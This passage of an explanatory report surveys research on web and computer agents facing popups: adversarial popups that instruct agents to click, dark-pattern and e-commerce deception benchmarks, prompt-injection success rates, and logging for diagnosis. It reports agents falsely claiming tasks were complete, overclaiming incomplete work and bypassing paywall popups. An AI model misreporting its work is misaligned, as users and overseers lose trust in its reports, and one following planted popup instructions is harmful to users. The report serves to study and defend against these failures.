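Training on successful runs helped a lot, but adding interruptions to those runs made almost no difference. The agent trained with interruptions solved two more of the 300 interrupted tasks than the agent trained without them, but four fewer of the uninterrupted tasks. With ARPO, interruptions during training made the agent worse at both kinds of task, perhaps because it had fewer successes to learn from.

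The gains also came mostly from familiar tasks. The ENVS model trained with interruptions solved 26 more interrupted tasks than the base model, and 19 of those were among the 86 tasks available for training. The interruptions in the test, however, were new to the model.

Training with interruptions did help with some other abilities. One test measures whether a model declines when asked to locate something that isn't on the screen. The base model did so 14.8% of the time, the clean ENVS version 1.9%, and the version trained with interruptions 16.7%. This could matter for popups, because an agent whose target is hidden behind a modal should notice that the target is missing instead of clicking where it expects to find it. However, the version trained with interruptions didn't complete many more tasks.

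### Newer models in seven agents

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models than the other experiments did. Six of its agents ran on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8, both since superseded. The benchmark has 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with 42 kinds of disturbance, which the paper calls noise.

For the web tasks, Wu and colleagues saved copies of pages from sites such as Amazon, the BBC and Google, and edited the code of those copies. A consent banner in this test is therefore part of the page itself and appears in both the DOM and the screenshot. Each agent had three attempts of up to ten steps and needed to succeed only once. GPT-5.5 judged the recorded runs, and its verdicts on task success matched those of human reviewers 94% of the time in a sample.

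All seven agents did worse with the disturbances. In relative terms, their success rates fell by between 13.8% (OpenManus, a web agent) and 78.6% (AppAgent, a phone agent). The strongest web agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and the weakest, WebVoyager, from 31.3% to 17.9%. The two phone agents each completed 14 of 35 tasks (40.0%) without disturbances. With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E completed 9 (25.7%) and AppAgent completed 3 (8.6%).

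Wu and colleagues don't give separate popup results for each agent. The closest figures are for visual disturbances, which include consent banners, popups with tiny close buttons, autoplaying videos and embedded frames. The category also includes small fonts, blurred pages and inverted colours.

| Agent | What the model receives | How it chooses a target | Relative loss from visual disturbances |
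|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Text from its tools | Tool calls | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | Coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | Screenshot with recognised text and icons | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Numbered screenshot and element text | Elements | 20.0% |
| Browser Use | Screenshot and DOM | Elements | 41.4% |
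| AppAgent (phone) | Labelled screenshot and element data | Elements | 62.5% |

Task success fell less for agents that clicked by coordinates than for agents that selected elements. Most of the visual disturbances here change how the page looks, and an agent with a fresh screenshot can aim around them. An agent that selects elements may instead have to pick from a list that the disturbance has changed. Coordinate agents did worse in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, where they failed whenever a late popup changed the layout and element agents passed, but those popups appeared between the observation and the click.

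The agents also differ in their instructions, their memory and how they recover from errors, so Wu and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory. OpenManus receives no picture, so a blurred page or a strange colour probably makes no difference to it. Its small loss is therefore weak evidence of how it handles a consent banner.

Results for individual disturbances are even less certain, because the 207 tasks were spread over 42 kinds of disturbance, an average of about five tasks each. Losses reached 100% for three kinds: an incoming-call screen on the phone, a phone notification, and another page embedded as a window in a web page. With so few tasks, a loss of 100% can mean that agents failed a handful of tasks they had previously completed.

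The step limit may add to the losses. A popup that takes two steps to close uses a fifth of the ten steps allowed, and an agent that then runs out of steps fails the task. The human reviewers finished their sample of disturbed tasks within ten steps, but the limit left little room for an agent that needed several tries to hit a close button.

Some of the disturbances are harmful, so the overall losses reflect traps as well as ordinary nuisances. In one recorded example, the agent had to look up a calorie count. On the clean page, it found the answer in Google's search results. On the altered page, a search popup appeared, and the agent typed its query there and pressed Enter, which did nothing. It then clicked the popup's search icon and landed on a page reading "You are hijacked!" It went back but finished without an answer. The share of runs without an unsafe action fell for every agent,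 including from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use.

### When the task still succeeds

A popup can also make an agent take a different route to the same result. Wu and colleagues measured this by comparing each disturbed run with a clean run of the same task, step by step. They counted the steps that had been replaced (*S*), left out (*D*) or added (*I*), and divided by the number of steps in the clean run (*N*):

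(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

If an agent buys a lamp in four steps and a popup adds one step to close it, the ratio of changed steps to original steps is 1/4, or 0.25. The average was 0.81 when both runs succeeded. Popups with an unusually small close button had the highest average of any disturbance, at 1.60. That would mean six or seven changed steps in a four-step task, far more than closing a popup should take.

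The comparison lacks a baseline because Wu and colleagues report only comparisons between clean and disturbed runs. They ran each clean task three times, so they could also have compared the clean runs with one another. Agents often take different routes on an unchanged page, and WAREX, a 2025 study that Bai and colleagues cite, found substantial variation when agents repeated identical tasks, so some of the 0.81 must be ordinary variation.

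The mildest disturbances give a rough idea of how much the agents' routes ordinarily vary. Successful runs with a heavy shadow behind the page's text, which shouldn't require any new action, averaged 0.24. If ordinary variation is near that level, small close buttons changed the agents' routes considerably. But the shadow and the small buttons may have appeared on different tasks, and some tasks allow many more routes than others.

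## Popups made to deceive agents

Developers want agents that get past obstacles, and people who make deceptive popups exploit this. When a popup covers the page and one button seems to dismiss it, an agent is likely to click the button without checking what else the click will do. The popup may come from the site's owner, an advertiser who bought the space, or an attacker who injected a script into the page. Anthropic lists advertisements and scripts among the many ways hostile instructions can reach a browser agent.

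People have cues that an agent may lack. They can see the browser's frame around the page, check the address bar after a click, and remember false virus alerts they have seen before. A screenshot of the page alone includes neither the frame nor the address. Native dialogs don't appear in such screenshots either, so an agent that works from them could in principle treat anything that looks like a native dialog as a fake or as a replica made by its own software. But the model would have to know how its software takes screenshots. A screenshot also doesn't usually show where a button leads, because that address is in the page's HTML.

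### The first systematic test

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) assumed an attacker who could add a popup to what the agent observes and who succeeded if the agent clicked it. By default, the attacker's knowledge included the user's request and where the popup would appear. The popup's text referred to that request and included an instruction to click. As in Sun and colleagues' later test, the popup existed only in the observation, so clicking it did nothing.

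The tests covered five models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on easy tasks from OSWorld and VisualWebArena. The table gives averages across the five models.

| Tasks | Observation | Steps with a popup on which the agent clicked it | Task success without popups | With popups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 desktop tasks | Screenshot | 93.0% | 15.2% | 3.2% |
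| 50 desktop tasks | Numbered screenshot and text | 92.4% | 35.6% | 6.4% |
| 72 web tasks | Numbered screenshot and text | 73.1% | 53.3% | 45.8% |

Overall, agents clicked the popup on 86% of these steps, and task success fell by 47% in relative terms. Success fell less for the web agents because more than half of their tasks took five steps or fewer, so a few correct clicks between the wrong ones were enough to finish. On a real site, the first wrong click might have opened another page or started a download, so the success rates understate the harm.

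The popup's words caused nearly all the clicks. Agents clicked a blank popup on at most 3.7% of steps, though it still cut GPT-4o's success rate on the web tasks from 63.9% to 52.8%. The highest click rates came from popups that used the user's real request, which an attacker usually wouldn't know. When the popup used a guess at the request or a generic virus alert instead, the click rate fell by a relative 61% on average. For GPT-4o on the web tasks, it fell from 62.1% to 8.0% or less.

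Simple defences did little. An instruction to ignore popups left GPT-4o's click rate on the web tasks at 60.3%. A second instruction, to ignore any on-screen request to click, helped a desktop agent but made no difference on the web. Click rates stayed above 55% even when the popup was labelled as an advertisement. When the software repeated the warning at every step, the desktop agent still clicked at least once in 32% of its tasks, and a small change to the popup's wording raised that to 44%. Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect the models couldn't distinguish a popup from the rest of the screen.

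Reading the agent's reasoning would not always reveal the attack either. In one run on an airline's site, the agent correctly wrote that it would click the departure field, but then followed the popup's instruction when it gave the coordinates.

### What happens after the click

In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) followed agents beyond the first click. Their tool is a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent and the website and can edit it on the way. A popup that the proxy adds is a real part of the page, with a working button.

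Researchers tested a popup that falsely promised a prize and had a large green button leading to an unrelated prank site. They tried it on the 112 tasks of REAL, a benchmark built from replicas of well-known sites such as Amazon and Uber.

| Model | Reported a problem at the start | Clicked the popup | Reported a problem later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 109 (97.3%) | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 15 | 97 (86.6%) | 79 |
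| GPT-OSS | 2 | 110 (98.2%) | 60 |

In each of a model's 112 runs, the agent either reported a problem immediately or clicked. After clicking, GPT-4o and Qwen agents eventually reported that the task was infeasible in about four in five runs, and GPT-OSS agents did so in just over half. In the remaining 21 GPT-4o, 18 Qwen and 50 GPT-OSS runs, the agent clicked and never reported a problem.

A late report at least tells the user that the task isn't done, but it can't undo the click. Some agents recognised the fake site and tried to leave, usually for another wrong site. Others continued the task on the fake site. One that should have been shopping on the Amazon replica typed "laptop" into the prank site's search bar.

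Kara and colleagues treat an immediate report as the preferred response. If the popup could be closed, closing it and continuing would be better. They write that agents typically handled harmless popups correctly when the popups had a close button, but they give no rates. It is therefore unclear how much of the clicking came from the false promise and how much from the lack of another obvious way forward.

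The proxy also produced three ordinary faults that a person would usually fix by reloading the page. The first was a network failure, with a ten-second delay and an error page, and the second was a server error. The third delayed the page's scripts by ten seconds, which left some buttons not working and some images missing. The next table shows GPT-4o's success rates for the first two, with and without an instruction to reload.

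| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to reload | Server error | Server error, told to reload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (660 tasks) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL (112 tasks) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager (643 tasks) | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebArena, the agent averaged 12.6 steps without a fault and about three with either error, because it tended to declare the task impossible and stop. WebVoyager's agent handled server errors better because its software sends it to Google when a page fails. The instruction to reload seems to have recovered almost all of that agent's lost performance, but the WebVoyager figures may be unreliable because the paper's text gives the gain on server errors as only 0.25%, while its table shows 11 points.

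Slow scripts had little effect on WebVoyager's live sites. They had a larger effect on WebArena and REAL, whose pages have fewer scripts, so each delay disables more of the page. On REAL, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times and Qwen2.5-VL 37 times, while GPT-OSS, which can't use screenshots, reloaded them only 15 times.

These agents often gave up when a reload would have fixed the page, yet carried on when a popup should have stopped them.

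### Newer models and more ordinary tricks

Most deceptive popups on the web target people and lead to outcomes such as unwanted subscriptions. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on these dark patterns, like those SusBench added to live sites. Its test environment, TrickyArena, has a mock shop, news site, streaming service and health portal, with 14 dark patterns that the researchers can switch on separately. One is a cookie popup with a bright button to accept everything and an option to refuse hidden several clicks away. With one dark pattern active, six agents running on GPT-4o fell for it 41% of the time on average.

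Two of the most capable agents were the easiest to deceive. Browser Use and Skyvern completed 76.3% and 72.0% of tasks on sites without tricks, and fell for the tricks 69.3% and 72.3% of the time. WebArena's agent completed 30.8% of tasks and fell for the tricks 14.9% of the time. Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings in which weaker agents had avoided a trick but failed the task. In most of them, the agent got stuck at the obstacle or never reached the trick. An agent can therefore have a low deception rate simply because it is bad at completing tasks.

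Agents did worse when they faced several obstacles at once. Skyvern avoided one popup when it appeared alone but fell for it when two others appeared with it. Agents given step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular trick still fell for it 43% of the time, though this test covered only two scenarios.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested newer models on 45 shopping tasks. Its tool, WebDecept, adds a popup with either a fixed message or one that a language model has tailored to the user's goal. The agents received a screenshot, an accessibility tree, and either a one-line warning that sites may be untrustworthy or a detailed set of safety rules. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent acted on the popup.

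| Model | Fixed message, warning | Fixed message, rules | Tailored message, warning | Tailored message, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 6% | 83% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 21% | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 41% | 100% | 89% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100% | 34% | 100% | 49% |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out within two months of each other, so a model's age is a poor guide to how well it resists these popups. With the detailed rules and only a screenshot, GPT-5.1 also avoided the fixed popup every time. But when the shop inflated the total at checkout by 20%, GPT-5.1 completed the purchase every time, even when instructed to check the total.

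Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) ran both benchmarks with a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, in *Before Acting, Change the State*. Without a defence, the deception worked in 29.5% of TrickyArena's cases with one trick, 54.4% of those with several, and 37.5% of WebDecept's cases. These figures include hidden charges and other tricks that aren't popups. They also come from a different agent, so the fall from 41% to 29.5% on TrickyArena doesn't measure progress in models alone. Yang and colleagues cite a worse result from *DECEPTICON* (2025), another benchmark of dark patterns, where more than 70% of the tasks ended badly.

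Models have improved faster against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent reads and follows as if it came from the user. In February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released that July, made its largest gains in agent safety against prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later release, notes further improvement.

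Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the true success rate could be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. Even a low rate could matter, because an advertisement shown to thousands of agents gets many attempts.

The tests also leave out much of what deceptive popups do. A popup can offer a free trial that later charges the user's card without containing any instruction aimed at a model, so an agent that resists every prompt injection could still sign the user up.

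### Closing popups or heeding them

An agent that closed every popup unread would avoid many attacks, but it would also miss warnings and consent questions. If a popup in the lamp shop reads "This lamp has no plug. Buy it anyway?", the user would want to know. Closing a popup isn't always safe either, because the popup's maker decides what the close button does. Following every popup's instructions would expose the agent to attack, and it has the same weakness as automatically accepting native dialogs.

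Deceptive popups are hard to recognize by appearance because a fake sign-in request can look just like a real one. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that agents running on a small open model fell for ordinary-looking popups about nine times in ten. A detector trained on those popups stopped all of them, but it also flagged 39% of harmless popups for agents that saw only screenshots and 77% for agents that also received page elements. If one popup in a thousand were hostile, even the lower rate would mean about 390 false alarms for each real attack, and users would soon stop reading them.

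Stopping at anything suspicious can also keep an agent from finishing its task. Under the detailed WebDecept rules, GPT-4o acted on far fewer of the fixed popups, but it completed only 16% of those tasks, compared with 13% under the brief warning. Shi and colleagues found that it often stopped at popups it could have closed.

A more promising approach is to compare the result of an action with what the user asked for. An agent sent to buy a lamp has no authority to start a subscription, even if the popup offering one is honest. Yang and colleagues' software makes this comparison before each action. If a shop has added an unrequested warranty to the cart, the software removes it and lets the agent continue to checkout. On TrickyArena's cases with one trick, the agent completed 86.4% of its tasks with this method, and the tricks worked in 4.5%. When the software only blocked the harmful action,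 the agent completed 51.1%.

The user's request doesn't settle every choice the agent faces. Ersoy and colleagues point out that some people accept certain cookies to make a site work better, so the agent may need to ask the user. If a shop inflates the total at checkout and offers no way to correct it, the agent should stop and tell the user why.

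## What missing information does to reliability

An agent can resist every deceptive popup and still fail because a harmless one was missing from its observation. A short calculation shows how much such an omission can reduce reliability, however capable the model is.

### Two pages with one observation

Suppose two pages give an agent the same observation, but one has a native dialog open that both the screenshot and the text omit. The right action is to answer the dialog if it is open and to click "Add to cart" if it isn't. Let *q* be the chance that the dialog is open, and suppose the agent can take only one action.

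The agent can't vary its choice with the page, since it can't tell the pages apart. Let *p* be the probability that it clicks the button. It succeeds if it clicks when there is no dialog, or answers when there is one:

success = (1 − *q*)*p* + *q*(1 − *p*) = *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*

This is a straight line in *p*, so its highest value is at one end. An agent that always clicks succeeds with probability 1 − *q*, and an agent that always answers the dialog succeeds with probability *q*. No policy can do better than

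max(*q*, 1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.3, always clicking works 70% of the time and always answering works 30%. Mixing the two works less often than always clicking. An agent that clicks 70% of the time, to match the odds, succeeds in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases.

A better model can raise the limit, but only by knowing more about when dialogs occur. Strictly, *q* is the chance of a dialog given everything the agent has observed so far. Suppose half the pages delete something and have a hidden confirmation dialog 55% of the time, while the other half are ordinary pages that have one 5% of the time. The overall rate is still 30%. An agent that recognises the deletion pages can answer a dialog on those and click as normal on the others, which succeeds 75% of the time instead of 70%. Better reasoning about the same observations can't reduce the remaining 25% failure rate.

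The limit also depends on the two pages needing different actions. If the popup the agent can't see is a footer banner that blocks nothing, clicking the button works on both pages, so missing the banner doesn't reduce the agent's reliability.

### Harmless tests and irreversible clicks

An agent that can take more than one action can start with a harmless one whose result differs between the pages. For example, an open native dialog pauses the page's scripts, so the agent could run a one-line script and see whether it returns. If the result always distinguished the pages, the agent could choose correctly every time after one extra step.

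Real tests are less certain, because a slow network can also cause a timeout. If the test is right 90% of the time on both kinds of page, an agent that follows it succeeds 90% of the time. Below 70%, the agent should ignore the test and click.

An agent can often test for a dialog by making the click it already intended. If it clicks "Add to cart" and nothing changes, it answers the dialog and clicks again. This takes one action 70% of the time and three otherwise, an average of 1.6. It works only if the agent treats the unchanged page as evidence of an obstacle and can answer a dialog it can't see.

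If the first action is irreversible, the agent gets the same information too late. Suppose the agent clicks "Place order", and its software dismisses an alert reading "Order received" without passing the message to the model. The page looks the same as before, so the agent can't tell whether the order went through or the click missed. Clicking again is right if the click missed, but otherwise it buys a second lamp. The second order would reveal what had happened, but the agent couldn't undo it, so the single-choice limit still applies. The agent could safely find out by opening the order history instead.

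Agents don't always check whether an action worked. In one run that Yin and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item on Amazon. When it submitted the return, the researchers' software sent back a fake success response. The agent declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order's status.

### Small gaps over a long task

A small chance of failure on each page becomes a large one over a long task. Let *f* be the share of pages with a popup, *h* the share of popups that the agent handles, and *n* the number of pages. If any popup it fails to handle ends the task, and nothing else goes wrong, the chance of success is

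(1 − *f*(1 − *h*))ⁿ

If popups appear on 20% of pages and the agent handles 90% of them, it gets through each page with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98. Its chance of getting through 20 pages in a row is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

| Popups handled | 5 pages | 20 pages | 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 95% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

To finish 95% of 20-page tasks, the agent would have to handle about 98.7% of popups. Scores of 90% and 99% could look similar in a test of single popups, but a user with a long task would notice the difference.

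The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that recover from a popup they first mishandled. It also assumes that the outcome on each page is independent of the others, which is doubtful when all the pages belong to one site and its popups share the same code. Suppose instead that the agent handles every popup on 90% of sites and no popup on the rest. It still handles 90% of popups on average, but a 20-page task on a single site succeeds about 90% of the time, because the failures are concentrated on a few sites.

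### Retries and shared blind spots

Retrying affects those two agents very differently. If an agent's failures are independent from page to page, its success rate rises from 67% to 89% with two attempts and 96% with three, provided someone can tell that an attempt failed. If it fails only on particular sites, its success rate stays at about 90%, because the same popup blocks every attempt.

Most agents probably have some failures of each kind. Let *b* be the share of tasks with a blind spot, meaning something that defeats every attempt, and let *r* be the chance that an attempt at any other task fails. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is

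*b* + (1 − *b*)*r*ᵏ

More attempts shrink the second term and leave *b* untouched.

Even recent models often fail the same items repeatedly. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, with only screenshots to work from. A program checked the saved files. The best models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, scored 98%. For Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, between 29% and 54% of the losses came from items the model got wrong in every attempt.

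Artificial Analysis audited seven models on document tasks and found that misreading accounted for between 48% and 100% of the points each model lost. The information was on the screen, but a model that misreads the same cell every time gains as little from a retry as one that never receives a dialog.

A second model that checks the work has the same problem if it gets the same observations. If three checkers each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in only 2.8% of cases. But if the screenshots omit a dialog, all three may approve the same failed task, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that it succeeded.

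Checkers can also accept an agent's claims too easily. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that models judging agents' runs treated confident closing messages as evidence of completion. On one set of tasks, they also treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as a sign of success.

### Reports of success

False completion is common among failed runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measured it on AppWorld, where coding agents do tasks in personal apps and a program checks the resulting databases. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success.

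How far a user can trust such a claim depends on the agent. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on the same 361 computer tasks.

| | Agent using Qwen3.7-Plus | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 | 113 |
| Claims of completion | 331 | 214 |
| False claims | 64 | 118 |
| Share of claims that were true | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Admissions of failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent's claims were more often true, but it reported failure in none of the 71 tasks it didn't solve. The weaker agent reported failure 142 times.

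On the altered websites that Yin and colleagues built to be difficult, four of the six text-based agents marked the task complete in 99% to 100% of their runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 marked only about 65% of their runs complete, but their claims were still unreliable, since 55% and 58% of those runs had failed.

Newer models still have this problem. In the office tests, Artificial Analysis counted 400 finished attempts that lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported that the work was done without mentioning any limitation. Some of those errors may have been small, since the tasks gave partial credit.

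Missing information explains only some false claims. An agent that never received an error dialog may have no evidence that it failed. Better screenshots wouldn't help when an agent skips half its work and claims to have finished, because its own history of actions already shows what it skipped. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied this second problem in review tasks, where agents often presented incomplete reviews as more complete than they were. The paper suggests that training may reward the appearance of completion, though it didn't test this.

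An agent can still report accurately when it can't tell whether it succeeded. "I clicked 'Place order' but saw no confirmation" is true whether or not the order went through, and the user learns what to check.

### BrowserArena's popup test

One experiment seems to link false completion directly to a popup the agent couldn't see. For *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) paid people to submit web tasks, compare two agents on each, and mark the steps that went wrong. Cookie banners were a recurring problem, so the researchers built a separate test around one.

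The researchers chose the BBC's website because it reliably showed their agents a privacy banner. GPT-4.1 wrote 80 tasks that only required finding information, such as the day's top ten headlines. Five models attempted them through Browser Use. Every model received a list of page elements, and all except DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, also received a numbered screenshot.

Another model, o4-mini, then read the trace of each run, the record of the agent's goals and actions. It judged whether the agent found a banner, whether it closed the banner, and whether it said it had completed the task. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

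| Model | Found a banner | Closed it (share of those found) | Marked the task complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 (0%) | 0 | 43 (53.75%) |
| o4-mini | 73 (91.25%) | 13 (17.81%) | 19 (23.75%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 (53.75%) | 2 (4.65%) | 6 (7.5%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 (98.75%) | 14 (17.72%) | 3 (3.75%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 (100%) | 6 (7.5%) | 2 (2.5%) |

Anupam and colleagues conclude that an agent needs images to detect the banner, and that R1 couldn't work out that its task was incomplete because it had no images. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

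The main problem is that nobody checked the answers. A task counted as "complete" if the agent said it was, and some of R1's 43 answers may have been correct. A banner can cover a headline while the headline's text remains in the page, and Browser Use had an action for extracting page content. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* describes the AI browsers Atlas and Comet reading the text of articles hidden behind subscription popups. If R1 did the same, it didn't need to close the banner.

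The other models' results also suggest that the banner wasn't the only obstacle. Llama 4 closed it in 14 runs but marked only three tasks complete, so in at least 11 runs it closed the banner but didn't claim success. o4-mini marked six more tasks complete than it closed banners.

R1's zero means o4-mini found no mention of a banner in R1's traces. R1 may still have had the banner's buttons in its list of elements and ignored them. Screenshots didn't guarantee detection. Gemini received them, but its traces mention a banner in only 43 of 80 runs.

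The paper's summary makes the stronger claim that R1 misleads users about closing the banner. The figures don't support this, since they record R1's claims to have finished its tasks but no claim that it closed anything.

The models also differ in their training, in how readily they report success, and in whether they can process images. R1 ranked first in users' votes on the 109 tasks in the main study, so it may simply have been good at finding information. A cleaner experiment would run one model with and without screenshots and check its answers against the site.

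The banner is mentioned in all of Claude's traces and none of R1's, so a reviewer who had only R1's traces would have no reason to suspect that the BBC showed one.

### Vendors' claims

TechRadar's September 2026 headline, *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, adds "despite claiming they can". The companies that sell the agents made those claims. The headline is easy to mistake for more evidence of false completion because it can be read as saying that the agents made the claims about their own work.

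The research is by the company Decodo, and Lagonsin (2026) describes the method more fully in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test*. Decodo rated 45 agents on ten functions, with up to two points for each. It first scored how clearly the vendor documented each function, then tested selected claims in practice, so a score partly reflects the quality of a product's documentation. Claude for Chrome and Amazon Nova Act scored highest, with 18 out of 20. None of the published figures measures how often an agent reports an unfinished task as done.

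Of the 35 tools in the study that documented multi-step tasks, 51% documented no confirmation step before an action the user couldn't undo. Seven of the tools with no documented confirmation step could also run while the user was away. Some may ask for confirmation without documenting it, but a buyer would have to test that.

### What a website's owner can see

A website's owner usually learns even less about a failure than the agent's user does. Zecchini (2026) points out in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* that an agent's session can look like a person's. An agent that retries a form eleven times may appear in the site's statistics as one unusually persistent visitor. The agent also won't report a broken button to the site's support team, as a person might.

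Zecchini is research director at Merj, a firm that sells services to website owners. Merj gave agents 100 purpose-built tests and then tried the agents on live pages. In one test, it gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels, the names that developers supply for screen readers. One agent, asked to save a document, clicked "Cancel" first in all 25 runs.

This looks like a blind spot rather than chance. If the agent's true probability of clicking "Cancel" first were below about 89%, it would do so 25 times in a row less than 5% of the time. Retrying would rarely help, and if "Cancel" discarded the document, a correct second click would come too late. But the result comes from one agent and labels designed to mislead it, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake on ordinary sites.

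Merj starts a monitoring session with a defined task and lets the agent choose its own steps. It records what the agent did, where the sequence broke, and whether the intended change occurred. This last check exposes false completions. The method covers only sessions that Merj starts, and Zecchini acknowledges that agents in ordinary use remain hard to observe.

He also warns that the findings apply to particular versions, since an agent that failed a test in December may pass it today. He concludes that only task-level tests on a company's own site can show whether agents work there. This conclusion suits Merj commercially, but it is reasonable because popups differ so much between sites.

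### What a log has to contain

A log or replay made only from the model's observations has the same gaps as the observations. To find an unseen popup, the developer needs to record:

- the model's exact input at each step, after any shrinking, filtering or cutting, with the time of capture;
- the unprocessed page and, where possible, a picture of the whole desktop;
- browser events, including each dialog's message and the answer that closed it;
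- each action, its time, and the element that a hit test found at the target;
- the final result from an independent source, such as the shop's order records.

By comparing these records, a reviewer can work out where the popup got lost.

| What went wrong | What the records would contain |
|---|---|
| The software didn't capture the popup | The popup is in the browser events or desktop picture, but not in the page capture |
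| The software filtered it out | It is in the unprocessed page, but not in the model's input |
| The model misread it | It is in the model's input, but the action ignores it or aims at the wrong place |
| It opened too late | It opened after the capture and before the action |
| The agent couldn't close it | It remains in later observations despite attempts to close it |

In the subscription example, one log line showing that Playwright had dismissed a confirmation would explain the whole failure. Permission requests are harder to log because Chrome sends no event for them, so a reviewer may need a screenshot of the whole desktop.

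Repeating the actions in a new browser may not reproduce the popup, because the site may show it only on a first visit or after a delay. The developer would also need to save the cookies, the server's responses and the timing. A more direct test is to give the model the same history with the popup's text added. If it then chooses the right action, the missing information probably caused the error.

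Even without these extra records, repeated actions are a useful warning. Invariant Labs' *What we've learned from analyzing hundreds of AI web agent traces* (2024) describes a search for WebArena runs in which an agent repeated an action at least five times and mentioned a dropdown menu. In one run, the agent kept clicking "Sort By" while the accessibility tree still listed the menu as closed. The interface gave the agent no working way to choose an option, so the developers added a way to do so.

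Invariant Labs found another fault by comparing successive observations. When the agent tried to replace a search query, the software inserted the new words into the old query. After Invariant Labs fixed the faults it had found, success rose from 24% to 31% on shop-administration tasks and from 30% to 46% on map tasks. The company also switched to a newer model, so the repairs don't account for all of the gain.

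An agent may click "Place order" once, receive an unchanged page and report success. Searching for loops won't catch this, so someone has to check whether the order exists.

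## Combining channels, checking results and avoiding the interface

Developers can use logs to find a missed popup after a run has failed. An agent can avoid such failures by observing the page through more than one channel, checking the result of each action, or doing the task through an API, which has no popups.

### Text by default, screenshots on request

The agent in *Building Browser Agents* works mainly from the accessibility tree. Its software sends the model a new text snapshot after every interaction, and the model can request a screenshot when the tree leaves something out, such as a chart. If the model needs to click something that appears only in the screenshot, a second model locates the clickable areas and returns them as a numbered list. A calendar day might become `ref=5 "14 November"`, which the main model can click like any other element.

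Relying on text keeps the agent cheap to run. The software keeps only the latest snapshot and a short written history, which held the model's input at about 12,600 tokens. With the full history, the input passed 43,000 tokens after 15 actions. On long pages, a small model first selects the relevant parts of the snapshot and is instructed to keep every modal and dialog. That exception is sensible, but the small model still has to recognise modals that the site hasn't declared as such. Trimming cut the cost of one long task by 57%, even though the agent made 34% more tool calls because it sometimes had to request missing text.

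Working from named elements also lets the software block dangerous clicks by refusing to click anything labelled "delete" or "refund" until the user confirms. A click at coordinates has no label to check. This safeguard restores some of the protection that a site loses when an agent's software accepts confirmation dialogs automatically.

The agent completed 45 of the 53 challenges (about 85%) in WebGames, a benchmark of small interactive web pages. People completed 95.7%, and the best agent tested by the benchmark's creators, Browser Use with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed about 50%. The founder of the company that makes the higher-scoring agent wrote the paper. The paper credits the result to the model and the range of tools as well as the design, so the 35-point lead doesn't measure the value of combining text with pictures. A fairer test would run the same agent with and without its screenshot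 tool.

The score is also weak evidence of how well the agent handles popups. Five of the eight failures were on challenges that needed precise vision, such as copying a pattern of pixels. Two were on arcade games too fast for an agent that takes three to five seconds per action, and one was on a challenge that needed fine control of the cursor. Popups may have been easy for this agent, or the challenges may have contained few of them.

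### When the agent has no reason to look

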